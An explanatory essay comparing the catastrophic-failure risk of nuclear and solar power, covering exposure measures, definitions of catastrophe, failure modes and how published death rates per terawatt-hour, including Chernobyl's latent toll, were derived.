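# How to compare the catastrophic-failure risk of nuclear power with that of a less-tested technology such as solar

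## What "less tested" means for nuclear and solar power

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms, and solar panels make it directly from sunlight. Each supplied a little under 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, so a government planning a power system will often compare them, including how badly each could go wrong. Nuclear plants have run since the mid-1950s and have caused few deaths per unit of electricity, but two accidents, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, dominate their safety record. Solar power has a shorter record at scale, with no catastrophic failure, meaning a single event that killed at least 1,000 people by a mainstream estimate or forced people out of a region for years.

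The record alone doesn't show whether solar is safer, as some people conclude, or has not yet run long enough for its worst accidents to happen, as others suspect. A safe technology would have a clean record like solar's, but a technology with rare, terrible accidents would usually have one in its early years too. Nuclear power's low death rate already includes its disasters, which counts in its favour, but the rate rests on two events and could easily have been higher or lower.

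### Risk and exposure

The risk of a technology depends on how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. Multiplying the two gives an expected number of deaths, usually per terawatt-hour of electricity (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). This average is useful, but it doesn't show whether the deaths come steadily or in rare, large accidents. Suppose that one technology kills one person every 10 TWh, in falls and electrocutions, and another has an accident only once in 10,000 TWh on average, but that accident kills 1,000 people. Both average 0.1 deaths per TWh. After 5,000 TWh, the first has caused about 500 deaths, enough to measure its rate, while the second has more likely than not caused none.

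How much a clean record is worth therefore depends on exposure, the amount of operation over which failures could have occurred. For nuclear accidents the natural unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year, because a meltdown happens to a reactor. Solar farms have no reactors, so analysts comparing the two technologies mostly use the electricity produced, measured in TWh or gigawatt-electric-years (GWe-years). One GWe-year is what a one-gigawatt plant produces running at full power for a year, or 8.76 TWh (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours). One death per GWe-year therefore equals about 0.11 deaths per TWh.

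An average reactor-year yields about three-quarters of a GWe-year of electricity, so the two units are not interchangeable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 415 reactors in operation in January 2026. *Global highlights for 2025* (World Nuclear Association, 2026) reports that the world's reactors supplied 2,702 TWh in 2025, or about 6.5 TWh per operating reactor.

### How much each technology has produced

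Published counts differ on whether nuclear or solar produced more electricity in 2025. The *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, puts solar at 2,778 TWh, just behind nuclear. Ember's nuclear figure was 2,812 TWh, as Lempriere (2026) reported in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026*, an annual review overseen by the consultant Mycle Schneider, puts solar ahead, with 2,783 TWh against 2,703 TWh for nuclear, according to Janzing (2026) in *Weltweite Stromherstellung*. The solar figures differ by only 5 TWh and the nuclear figures by 109 TWh, so the gap between the two counts comes almost entirely from how each organisation counts nuclear output.

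The likely cause is that some of these figures are gross and others net. Gross output is everything a plant's generator produces, and net output is what remains for the grid after the plant has run its own equipment. The World Nuclear Association's *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals* draws the same distinction for capacity. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) defines a reactor's electrical energy as net, measured at the plant's outlet after deducting the plant's own use and transformer losses. The Status Report's 2,703 TWh is nearly identical to the World Nuclear Association's 2,702 TWh, and both look like net figures. Ember's figure appears to be gross, because Ember works with the Energy Institute on the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, and Our World in Data's *Electricity generation from solar power* (2026) describes the Review's solar series as gross generation.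 If reactors use about 4% of what they generate, that accounts for the whole gap. Solar panels use very little of their own output, so the solar figure is almost the same whether gross or net.

Solar therefore passed nuclear in net generation in 2025, but nuclear kept a lead of 34 TWh in gross generation, which Ember expected it to lose in 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported a higher nuclear figure of 2,850 TWh from the International Energy Agency. These differences matter little for accident rates, because changing the amount of electricity by a few per cent changes the death rate by only a few per cent, and estimates of the number of deaths differ by far more than that.

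The running totals matter more, but they have to be reconstructed. For solar, Ember gives output for 2015, 2022 and 2025. PV Tech's yearly increases (331 TWh in 2023, 479 in 2024 and 636 in 2025) fill in 2023 and 2024. Output for 2016 to 2021 has to be interpolated, and output before 2015 depends on an assumption about early growth.

| Period | Solar output (TWh) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2015 | 500–1,250 | 256 TWh in 2015; before that, output doubling every year (low total) or every three years (high total) |
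| 2016–2021 | 3,800 | Steady growth of 27% a year between the 2015 and 2022 figures from Ember |
| 2022 | 1,333 | Ember |
| 2023 | 1,663 | 2024 output minus 479 |
| 2024 | 2,142 | 2025 output minus 636 |
| 2025 | 2,778 | Ember |
| Total | 12,200–13,000 | |

A round figure of 12,500 TWh through 2025 is close enough. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from the last four years.

Nuclear power's total is harder to determine because the public yearly series do not go back far enough. The IAEA's *Trend in Electricity Supplied* adds up to about 50,800 TWh for 2005–2024, with Ukraine's reactors missing from the last three years. The total for the whole period can be estimated indirectly from avoided emissions. The World Nuclear Association estimates that nuclear generation since 1970 has avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with gas-fired plants, and that it now avoids about 1.25 billion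 tonnes a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 35 years of present output, or some 94,000 TWh.

Reactor-years can be used to calculate an upper estimate of nuclear power's total output. The IAEA had counted 20,551 reactor-years by mid-January 2026. Since 2005 the average reactor in its yearly series has supplied about 5.9 TWh a year, and at that rate 20,551 reactor-years would have yielded roughly 122,000 TWh. That is too high, because the reactors of the 1950s and 1960s were small and reactors stood idle more in earlier decades. A total of 100,000 TWh is well between the two estimates, though it could be off by a tenth.

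Through 2025, nuclear power had generated about 100,000 TWh (11,400 GWe-years) over 20,500 reactor-years. Solar had generated about 12,500 TWh (1,430 GWe-years), so its exposure by this measure was one-eighth of nuclear power's. Nuclear power had two catastrophic accidents in that time, or one per 50,000 TWh. At the same underlying rate, the expected number of solar catastrophes by now would be 12,500 ÷ 50,000, or 0.25, so it would be unsurprising to see none.

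Solar's exposure is growing fast, however. If annual output rises in 2026 by as much as it did in 2025, solar will generate about 3,400 TWh that year, more than a quarter of its cumulative output through 2025. If annual output keeps rising by the same amount each year, solar's cumulative output would reach nuclear power's present total in about 2038.

### Four senses of "tested"

"Tested" can refer to how much electricity a technology has produced, how many years it has been in use, how many independent units have run, or how much experience people have of using it to supply a large share of a grid. Solar and nuclear power each score very differently across these measures.

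Nuclear and solar power are almost the same age. Researchers at Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the IAEA's seventy years of reactor experience begin in the same year. But solar became a large source of power much later. Nuclear output grew rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s, whereas solar produced just 256 TWh in 2015, less than a tenth of its 2025 output.

Some faults take decades to appear, so the age of the equipment matters. The World Nuclear Association put the mean age of the world's operable reactors at 33 years in August 2026, and counted 46 that had started up more than 50 years earlier. Reactor operators therefore have plenty of evidence about old reactors. Most of the world's solar panels are less than ten years old. Some are much older and give useful evidence about ageing, but they are few and their designs differ from those now mass-produced.

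Solar is the more tested technology when measured by the number of separate units. In total, 653 power reactors had operated by the end of 2024. There are many millions of solar installations, from rooftops to desert plants, in nearly every climate and with owners of all levels of competence. If ordinary solar installations tended to kill large numbers of people, we would have seen it by now. The common hazards of panels, such as electric shocks, roof fires and falls, occur often enough to measure.

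The size of solar's track record also depends on the unit of exposure. A gigawatt of solar panels yields only about 1.3 TWh a year, going by the capacity figures in Bellini (2026), *Solar surpasses nuclear power globally for first time*, because panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity has yielded nearly 7 TWh a year since 2005. Dividing each technology's total output by its yield gives roughly 9,500 gigawatt-years of installed capacity for solar and perhaps 15,000 for nuclear. For a hazard that is present whether or not the equipment is generating, solar's record is therefore more than half the size of nuclear power's, compared with an eighth when measured by output.

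A large number of units is strong evidence only if the units fail independently. Units that share a flaw, a controller or an outside shock can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Chinese factories make 98% of the world's solar wafers and 85% of its panels, and many installations use the same models of inverter, the device that converts a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. A million installations with the same inverter software provide a million tests of the wiring and the weather, but something much closer to one test of how that software responds to a bad command. Reactors also share designs and sites, so 20,500 reactor-years are not 20,500 independent trials.

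The nuclear record also does not apply equally to every reactor. Most of those reactor-years come from older designs, while four of the six reactors that first joined the grid in 2024 are newer designs: two Chinese HPR1000s, an American AP1000 and a French EPR. The French unit, Flamanville 3, started supplying electricity on 21 December 2024, so it had less than two reactor-years of operation by early December 2026. Small modular reactors have even less operating experience. Canada began building its first BWRX-300 only in 2026, and China was still testing its Linglong One demonstration reactor, according to Bellini.

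A new reactor design takes a good deal from older ones, including familiar fuel and decades of lessons from past accidents. A reactor that has never run should therefore get some credit for the 20,500 reactor-years of past operation, but not all of it, and how much is a matter of judgement. A country choosing between solar panels and a new type of reactor may well find that the reactor is the less tested of the two.

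Solar is least tested as the main source of a grid's electricity. Nuclear power supplied 68.1% of France's electricity and 64.4% of Slovakia's in 2025, and fourteen countries got at least a quarter of their electricity from it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. Solar's share of world generation was 8.7%, almost the same as nuclear's 8.8%, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, but it is spread much more evenly among countries. It was about 11% in China and 9% in both India and the United States. Even with wind added, the share in the European Union was 30%, according to figures in the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*.

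Solar's share can be much higher for a few hours at a time. On 10 July 2026 it met 72% of demand on California's main grid at its afternoon peak, according to *6 Records Solar and Storage Have Crushed* (2026) by SEIA, the US solar industry's trade group. Afternoons like that give engineers evidence about how a grid behaves when most of its power comes through inverters, but much less about nights, long cloudy spells and winters, when a solar-based system would have to rely on storage or other plants.

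Storage is newer still, with more than 78% of the world's grid battery capacity dating from 2023 to 2025, according to Bellini. Ember estimates that the batteries added in 2025 could shift only about 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours, though Chile and Australia each installed enough to shift over half of their new solar generation. But no large grid has yet run for a full year with solar supplying most of its electricity, and the safety record of rooftop panels can't rule out a failure of the whole grid.

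## Deciding what counts as a catastrophic failure

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Nuclear power has two catastrophic failures on record and solar has none, but those counts depend on the definition of catastrophic failure, and specialists have never agreed on one. Many comparisons of energy accidents draw on ENSAD, a database that the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, set up in the 1990s. *Final report on quantification of risk indicators for sustainability assessment* (Burgherr, Hirschberg and Cazzoli, 2008) extended its coverage to 2005 and found no commonly accepted definition of "severe accident". One database of offshore accidents set the threshold at more than one death, or the total loss of a rig or ship. Two other researchers set the threshold at five deaths or any release of hazardous material. *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies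 for the Energy Transition* (Spada and Burgherr, 2023) still found no common definition.

An accident counts as severe in ENSAD if it meets any one of seven criteria:

- at least 5 deaths
- at least 10 people injured
- at least 200 people evacuated
- an extensive ban on eating certain food
- a release of more than 10,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons
- an enforced clean-up of at least 25 square kilometres of land and water
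- an economic loss of at least $5 million in 2000 prices

Some of these thresholds are very low. Five million dollars in 2000 is roughly $9.5 million today, so a hailstorm that wrecked a fifth of a 100-megawatt solar farm could count as a severe accident without hurting anyone. Published comparisons mostly use only the five-death threshold, because deaths are the best-recorded harm. *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks* (2010), from the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also uses the five-death threshold.

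A threshold of five deaths is sensible for comparing coal with gas but poor for comparing catastrophes, because the number of accidents that kill at least five people is a bad guide to the number that kill thousands. Burgherr and colleagues counted 2,368 energy accidents with five or more immediate deaths between 1970 and 2005. Coal had 1,588 of them and nuclear power had one, Chernobyl. The coal accidents killed 20 people each on average, mostly in mine explosions. Hydropower had 13 accidents, but they killed 30,021 people, almost as many as coal's 31,939. Three accidents caused more than a third of the deaths from all energy sources: the Banqiao and Shimantan dam failures in China (26,000 deaths, which the database treats as one accident), a tanker's collision with a Philippine ferry (4,386) and a tank-truck crash in an Afghan tunnel (2,700).

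A low threshold is also a problem for newer technologies, which may have had no accidents above it. Spada and Burgherr dealt with this by counting every fatal wind-power accident, then scaling down the death rate in proportion to the share of accidents that killed five or more people, which they put at 5%. But their data contain 57 fatal accidents and 61 deaths. Each accident killed at least one person, so at most one can have killed five, which makes the share less than 2%.

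The working definition of a catastrophic failure (at least 1,000 deaths by a mainstream estimate, or a region emptied for years) sets a much higher threshold. A mainstream estimate is one from an official body or an established research institute. The figure of 1,000 is round, but it avoids having to choose between estimates of Chernobyl's death toll. Those that Burgherr and colleagues cite range from 4,000 to 33,000 eventual deaths, so all of them exceed 1,000, but only some exceed 10,000. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American plant, falls far short of the threshold. A federal estimate in the transcript of the *Third Meeting* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put the expected cancer deaths at fewer than one.

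### Latent deaths and lost land

Other harms are harder to compare than deaths. Burgherr and colleagues note that sources outside the insurance industry often mix insured losses with total losses, or don't specify which they report. Counts of injured people and evacuees are less complete than counts of the dead.

Counting deaths is difficult because some occur decades after the accident. Chernobyl killed 31 people immediately, and nearly all of its estimated toll consists of latent deaths, chiefly from radiation-induced cancer. Burgherr and colleagues reasonably report these separately, because they come from one accident and rest on projections over 70 years. But a definition limited to immediate deaths would leave out the main way reactor accidents kill. The working definition therefore includes latent deaths for both nuclear and solar power. If a solar factory released a carcinogen, any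 resulting cancer deaths would count.

The clause on lost land is less even-handed because, although it names no technology, in practice it fits nuclear accidents. In Burgherr and colleagues' models, severe land contamination came almost entirely from caesium and strontium, and could make an area unusable for 20 years or more. The acids and silicon compounds used in solar factories don't persist like that. Burgherr and colleagues also use land contamination as a measure of risk, but only for nuclear power, so every other technology gets a perfect score on it by default.

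The clause is still worth keeping because losing a home and a town for years is a serious harm even if nobody dies. Without it, Chernobyl would still qualify, but Fukushima would qualify only if deaths from the stress of the evacuation count, because mainstream estimates of its radiation deaths are far below 1,000. Without Fukushima, nuclear power has had one catastrophe in 100,000 TWh instead of one in 50,000, which makes it look twice as safe. If solar had the same rate as nuclear power, the expected number of solar catastrophes to date would then be about 0.13 instead of 0.25, so solar's clean record would be even weaker evidence that it is safer.

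A fairer definition might also include a harm that a solar-based system could plausibly cause, such as leaving a region without electricity for months. No solar failure has done that, so adding it would not change the current count, but it would affect forecasts.

### Where the energy chain stops

Accidents happen at every stage of an energy chain, from mining and manufacture to waste. More than 95% of deaths in severe coal accidents occurred in mines, so comparing only power stations would leave out nearly all of them. For nuclear power, the chain includes uranium mining, enrichment, the reactor, and the storage and disposal of used fuel. For solar, it includes quartz mining, silicon purification, cell and panel manufacture, installation, operation and scrapping.

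The hard question for solar is whether to include batteries. They would add to solar's risk, because a longer energy chain has more places for accidents. Spada and Burgherr found higher death rates for coal and gas plants that capture their carbon dioxide, and they attribute this to the extra steps of transporting and storing it. But leaving batteries out means comparing a nuclear plant, which runs at night, with a solar plant that doesn't.

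An analyst can avoid this problem by specifying what service the electricity has to provide and including whatever each technology needs to provide it. Solar needs no storage to supply electricity at noon. To supply a city all year, it needs storage or other plants, while nuclear power needs reserves for when a large reactor suddenly stops. Herbert Inhaber took this approach too far in 1978 when he counted deaths from coal-fired backup as part of solar's risk.

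### Whose deaths they are

Accidents often happen far from the people who use the electricity. Burgherr and colleagues observe that rich countries "import fatalities with their fuel", so they add to those countries' total a share of the deaths from mining and transport elsewhere, in proportion to net fuel imports. Solar should be counted the same way, because most of the world's panels come from China. If a silicon plant there exploded, part of the toll should count toward solar electricity in Germany or Brazil.

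Accidents can also have several causes. ENSAD assigns the Philippine ferry disaster to oil because the ferry collided with an oil tanker. It leaves the 1993 collapse of China's Gouhou dam, which killed 1,250 people, out of the energy total because the dam was mainly for irrigation and water supply. Both decisions are defensible, but the first is based on what was present at the accident and the second on what the structure was for.

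A more consistent rule is to count a death against a technology if it probably would not have happened had the alternative supplied the same electricity. Under this rule, drownings in the 2011 tsunami don't count against nuclear power, since the wave would have come anyway. Deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima do count where people left because of the reactor accident, even if officials moved more people than they needed to. The drawback is that somebody has to judge what would have happened otherwise, and people who favour different technologies will judge differently.

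### The ways each technology could fail

The table gives the main candidates for a catastrophic failure, including some that have never happened.

| Failure mode | Physical mechanism | Part of the technology? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear: core damage with release | Cooling fails, heat from radioactive decay melts the fuel, and caesium and iodine escape through a damaged or bypassed containment building | Yes |
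| Nuclear: spent-fuel fire | A storage pool drains, and the metal cladding of recently used fuel overheats, burns in air and lets caesium escape | Yes |
| Nuclear: attack on a plant | Attackers cut off power and cooling or breach the buildings, causing core damage or a spent-fuel fire | Disputed |
| Nuclear: spread of weapons capability | A state uses the enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or trained staff of a power programme to make bomb material | Disputed |
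| Solar: chemical release in manufacture | A tank of trichlorosilane, a liquid used in purifying silicon, bursts and reacts with moist air, and hydrogen chloride gas drifts over housing | Yes |
| Solar: battery fire | One lithium-ion cell overheats and sets off its neighbours, giving off toxic and explosive gases | Only if the chain includes storage |
| Solar: grid collapse | Many inverters disconnect together because they share a setting, a fault or a bad command, and supply falls faster than reserves can replace it | Disputed |
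| Solar: long loss of sunlight | Particles from a huge eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war dim the sun for months or years | Disputed |

The attribution rule counts the extra deaths from an attack on a reactor against nuclear power, because a reactor contains radioactive material that an attacker can release and a solar farm does not. The case for leaving attacks out is that the attacker causes the deaths, and that armies and terrorists can also strike dams and chemical works. Burgherr and colleagues judged that the most likely successful attack would destroy a plant's switchyard and transformers, cutting its power and causing a meltdown with a small leak. They expected 300 to 1,000 deaths, which only just reaches the threshold. They also rated the effects of an attack on a ten-point scale, giving nuclear plants 10 and solar panels 2 to 3.

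The spread of weapons is the most disputed item and potentially the largest, because a nuclear war could kill so many people that even a small increase in its probability would outweigh every reactor accident. Those who include it point out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and that India made its 1974 explosive with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Those who leave it out reply that the Indian reactor was a research reactor, not a power station, and that a government still has to decide to build a bomb. They add that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had bombs before they had nuclear power stations, that Israel and North Korea have bombs but no such stations, and that most countries with power reactors have never built a bomb.

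Burgherr and colleagues scored the risk of spreading nuclear weapons as 1 for every nuclear technology and 0 for everything else, which is too crude to help with a decision. A first enrichment plant in a country without nuclear weapons may add a good deal to the danger, while another reactor in France, which already has them, adds almost nothing. It is best to leave the spread of weapons out of the accident count and assess it separately for each country.

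One argument for counting grid collapse as a solar failure is that many solar inverters share software, so a single fault could affect them all at once. The argument against is that grid operators choose the settings and the reserves, and that grids collapsed long before they had solar panels. Reactors can also fail together. In 2022 more than half of France's reactors were out of service at one point, several of them because of the same kind of corrosion. An analyst who counts shared inverter faults against solar should also count shared reactor faults against nuclear.

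If a volcanic eruption blocked sunlight for a long time, a country that depended on solar panels would lose electricity that reactors would have kept supplying. Any resulting deaths would count against solar under the attribution rule, even though the panels didn't cause the eruption. But the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo reduced total sunlight at the ground by only a few per cent, and an event large enough to cripple solar power would also ruin harvests. Most of the deaths from famine would happen whatever the source of electricity.

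### Listing failures without inventing them

Anyone with enough imagination can make either list longer, so a proposed failure should come with a mechanism, meaning a sequence of physical steps from the first fault to the deaths. It should also identify the energy or toxic material that would cause the harm. These requirements exclude the idea that a continent's solar panels could all explode, because panels store almost no energy, and the idea that a power reactor could explode like an atomic bomb, because its uranium is not enriched enough.

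Energy alone is not enough to judge by. Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, the damaged core was still giving off slightly more than a megawatt of heat, according to testimony to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. At that rate, the core would take about six weeks to release as much energy as a large one-gigawatt-hour battery stores. The reactor is more dangerous because its heat can drive out radioactive material. Likewise, the danger from a silicon plant depends mainly on how much toxic liquid is in its tanks and how many people live downwind. The 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed about 5,000 people, shows that a chemical release can pass the threshold, but hydrogen chloride is much less poisonous than the gas that escaped there.

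Some analysts would keep even far-fetched failures on the list and give them a small probability, such as 1%. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to this habit in a different debate, about how much weight to give the distant future. In the "nontrivial probability gambit", as he calls it, someone proposes an enormous outcome and, with little evidence, gives it a probability that looks modest but still produces a huge expected harm. Suppose a critic of solar power gives a 1% chance to a failure that kills 10 million people. That is 100,000 expected deaths, three times the highest estimate for Chernobyl cited above. A critic of nuclear power can answer with a 1% chance of 20 million deaths, but neither critic has offered any evidence about power stations. Thorstad calls this the "naming game" and says the only way out is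 to argue about which claims are more plausible.

Thorstad adds that most such claims must have tiny probabilities, because competing stories about the future can't all be true. This argument applies less well to energy. A battery fire doesn't rule out a chemical leak, so many failure modes can each have a substantial probability. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied under the essay that his 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that an unlikely outcome can still matter if the stakes are high enough. He is right about the stakes, but we still have to estimate how likely the outcome is.

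The better reply to Thorstad is that failures nobody listed do happen. In May 1979 Herman Dieckamp, president of the company that owned Three Mile Island, told the President's Commission under oath that the company's engineers had designed for extreme malfunctions, yet the accident's impact went far beyond anything they could have projected. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining the reactor's cooling water. The control-room light showed only whether the valve had received a command to open, not whether it was open. The operators believed the system was full, so they cut back the emergency water. According to one operator, several hundred alarms went off at the start. The alarm printer fell far behind. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak.

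The combination of events at Three Mile Island surprised the operators. Engineers already knew that a reactor could lose its coolant and that the fuel would then overheat, and this valve had stuck open before. The accident is therefore good evidence that a known danger can arise in unforeseen ways, but much weaker evidence for dangers with no physical source. Spada and Burgherr make the related point that when a technology is judged by its record, an accident worse than any so far remains possible.

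Each list should therefore include an entry for unforeseen failures, with a probability estimated from the record of similar technologies. The harm from most such failures is limited by the amount of hazardous material on site, such as the fuel in a reactor's core and storage pools or the chemicals in a silicon plant's tanks. Grid collapse is an exception because people die from the lack of electricity. The death toll depends on how many people lose power and for how long.

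## Counting the deaths on record

Comparisons of nuclear and solar power often quote death rates of 0.03 per TWh for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. Both figures come from Hannah Ritchie's article for Our World in Data, *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* A European town of 150,000 people uses about 1 TWh a year, so at these rates, supplying it would cause one death every 33 years with nuclear power or one every 50 years with solar. In May 2026, the site's data page, *Death rates per unit of electricity production*, still gave the same sources for the rates.

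The two rates look like a matched pair, but they cover different years and count different kinds of death.

| | Nuclear | Solar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per TWh | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Years covered | 1965–2021 | 1990–2013 |
| Electricity produced (TWh) | 96,876 | Roughly 130–780 |
| Deaths behind the rate | 2,747 | Roughly 2–15 |
| What counts | Two disasters | Any fatal accident the researchers found |

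### Where nuclear power's 0.03 comes from

Ritchie adds 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and divides the total by the 96,876 TWh that reactors generated from 1965 to 2021, which gives 0.028 deaths per TWh. Including output up to 2025 would raise the divisor to about 108,000 TWh, within 10% of the round figure used earlier. The rate would still round to 0.03.

Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) explains most of the 433. The explosion killed two workers, and 28 more workers and firemen died of acute radiation sickness within weeks. Another 19 survivors of the sickness had died by 2006. Ritchie counts all 19, although their causes of death included heart attacks, tuberculosis and an injury. The remaining 384 are estimated deaths from thyroid cancer. Between 1991 and 2015, doctors in Ukraine, Belarus and the exposed regions of Russia found 19,233 thyroid cancers in people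 who were under 18 at the time of the accident. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, attributes about a quarter of these, 4,808 cases, to radiation. Thyroid cancer is usually curable. Ritchie assumes that 8% of these patients will die of it, the top of a range of 2% to 8%, though only 15 had died by 2005.

These choices are cautious because each one raises the toll. But the 433 leaves out any other cancers among the millions of people who received small doses of radiation, and that omission could affect the toll much more than all these choices together.

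Of Fukushima's 2,314 deaths, the Japanese government attributes one to radiation, that of a worker who died of lung cancer. The other 2,313 people died from the stress and disruption of the evacuation, in which more than 160,000 people left their homes and some patients had to leave hospitals and care homes. The earthquake and tsunami had struck the same region, so it is hard to say how many of these people would have died without the reactor accident. The evacuation deaths make up 84% of all the deaths in the nuclear rate, which is the best-known figure for nuclear safety. Without them the rate would be 0.004 instead of 0.03.

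An earlier version of Ritchie's article, *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Our World in Data, 2017), put nuclear power at 0.07 deaths per TWh. It used 4,000 deaths for Chernobyl and 574 for Fukushima, and added 0.022 deaths per TWh for occupational deaths, mostly in uranium mining and milling. Later changes to these counts more than halved the rate, with no change in reactor safety. Lowering Chernobyl's toll took about 0.04 off the rate, raising Fukushima's added about 0.02, and dropping the occupational deaths took off 0.02.

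Leaving out the miners also makes the comparison with solar uneven, because solar's rate includes workers who died building a factory, while nuclear's includes nobody who died mining uranium or building a reactor. Adding back the old occupational allowance would raise nuclear's rate to 0.05.

### Chernobyl's latent deaths

Published estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll range from a few hundred to more than 60,000, partly because they count different people. The World Health Organization announced in *Chernobyl* (2005) that up to 4,000 people could eventually die. That figure covers only the 600,000 or so people with the highest doses: emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018) compares it with two wider counts. The predicted toll rises to 9,000 when the count includes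 all of the roughly 6 million people in the contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. For 570 million people across Europe, it is 16,000, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 6,700 to 38,000.

All three predictions use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. If that is true, the number of deaths depends only on the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses. Dose is measured in sieverts, and a typical European receives about a thousandth of a sievert (1 millisievert) a year from natural sources. At a risk of 10% per sievert, giving 1 sievert to each of 100 people would cause 10 deaths, and so would giving 1 millisievert to each of 100,000 people.

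The higher estimates also multiply a collective dose by a risk per sievert. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Reassessing the Chernobyl death toll* describes one that multiplies 400,000 person-sieverts by a risk of 10% per sievert to get 40,000 deaths. *The Chernobyl death toll*, from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, gives 60,000, or 30,000 if small doses do less harm than the model assumes. The average European dose in Cardis and colleagues' table, 0.5 millisieverts by 2005, implies about 335,000 person-sieverts over a lifetime, so their 16,000 deaths correspond to a risk of about 5% per sievert. Most of the gap between 16,000 and 40,000 therefore comes from the assumed risk per sievert rather than the estimated dose.

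The biological case for the linear model is that radiation can damage a cell without killing it. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* explains that cells sometimes repair this damage badly, and a badly repaired cell may turn cancerous many years later. If one such cell can be enough to cause cancer, every additional dose adds a little to the risk. Cardis and colleagues note that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence and endorsed the model. *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026) reports that most scientists accept it. But Gale, a doctor who treated Chernobyl's radiation victims in 1986, calls the predictions of later deaths "fundamentally unverifiable."

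The main argument against the model is that it uses evidence from large doses to estimate the effects of very small ones. Much of that evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received their doses in an instant. Most people exposed by Chernobyl received theirs over decades, which may have given their cells more time to repair the damage. Over the first 20 years, the average European dose from the accident was a fortieth of the dose from natural sources. UNSCEAR concluded in 2008, and again in 2018, that it did not expect such doses to harm the general public. The model could also underestimate the risk, since the American committee thought the true risk at low doses might be anywhere from below the standard estimate to twice that estimate.

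Ritchie adds that cancer rates in Ukraine are no higher near the plant than farther away, and infers that there is a dose below which radiation does no harm. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the predicted effect is small enough to miss. *Cancers after Chornobyl* describes a study of 360,700 people in contaminated parts of Ukraine, whose average external dose was 22.4 millisieverts. By 2016 the national registry had recorded 26,979 cancers among them, with no overall excess of solid tumours. But at 10% per sievert, the linear model predicts only about 800 extra cancer deaths over their lifetimes, and changes in smoking, diagnosis or record-keeping could easily hide an effect that small. The study did find an excess of cancer in the thyroid, the organ that received by far the highest doses, with 450 cases against an expected 347.5.

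The effect would be even harder to see across Europe. If a fifth of 570 million people die of cancer, that is 114 million deaths, and chance alone would typically move the total by about 10,000 in either direction. An extra 16,000 deaths would barely stand out even in perfect records, so cancer statistics can't show whether Chernobyl's wider toll is zero or 16,000.

Regulators have to choose a rule anyway, and most base their dose limits on the linear model. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider the model and issue revised rules by November 2026. Dropping the model would change the requirements for American reactor operators, but we would know no more about how small doses affect people.

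The table shows the nuclear rate under each toll, with Fukushima's 2,314 deaths and the 96,876 TWh held constant.

| Chernobyl deaths | Who or what the estimate covers | Total with Fukushima | Deaths per TWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 433 | Workers, firemen and thyroid cancers from childhood exposure | 2,747 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | The 600,000 people with the highest doses | 6,314 | 0.07 |
| 9,000 | About 6 million people, including all contaminated areas | 11,314 | 0.12 |
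| 16,000 | 570 million people across Europe | 18,314 | 0.19 |
| 30,000 | Campaign group's estimate, with less harm from small doses | 32,314 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 | Collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts at 10% per sievert | 42,314 | 0.44 |
| 60,000 | Campaign group's estimate, with the linear model in full | 62,314 | 0.64 |

Using 433 means assuming that small doses caused no deaths, which nobody has shown. An analyst who thinks the linear model is as likely to be right as to be completely wrong at low doses should average the two death counts, 433 and 16,000. The average is about 8,200, which gives a rate of 0.11.

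### The few deaths behind solar's 0.02

Our World in Data took its solar rate for 1990–2013 from *Balancing safety with sustainability* (Sovacool, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), a study of accidents in eight low-carbon energy systems. The researchers searched academic databases and news reports for any unintentional event at an energy facility that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. Their database contains 686 accidents from 1950 to 2014.

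Solar power generated little electricity for most of that period. Under the growth assumptions used earlier for the years before 2015, the world's panels had generated between 130 and 780 TWh by the end of 2013. A rate of 0.02 therefore corresponds to between 2 and 15 deaths worldwide. With so few deaths, one more bad accident could have doubled the rate.

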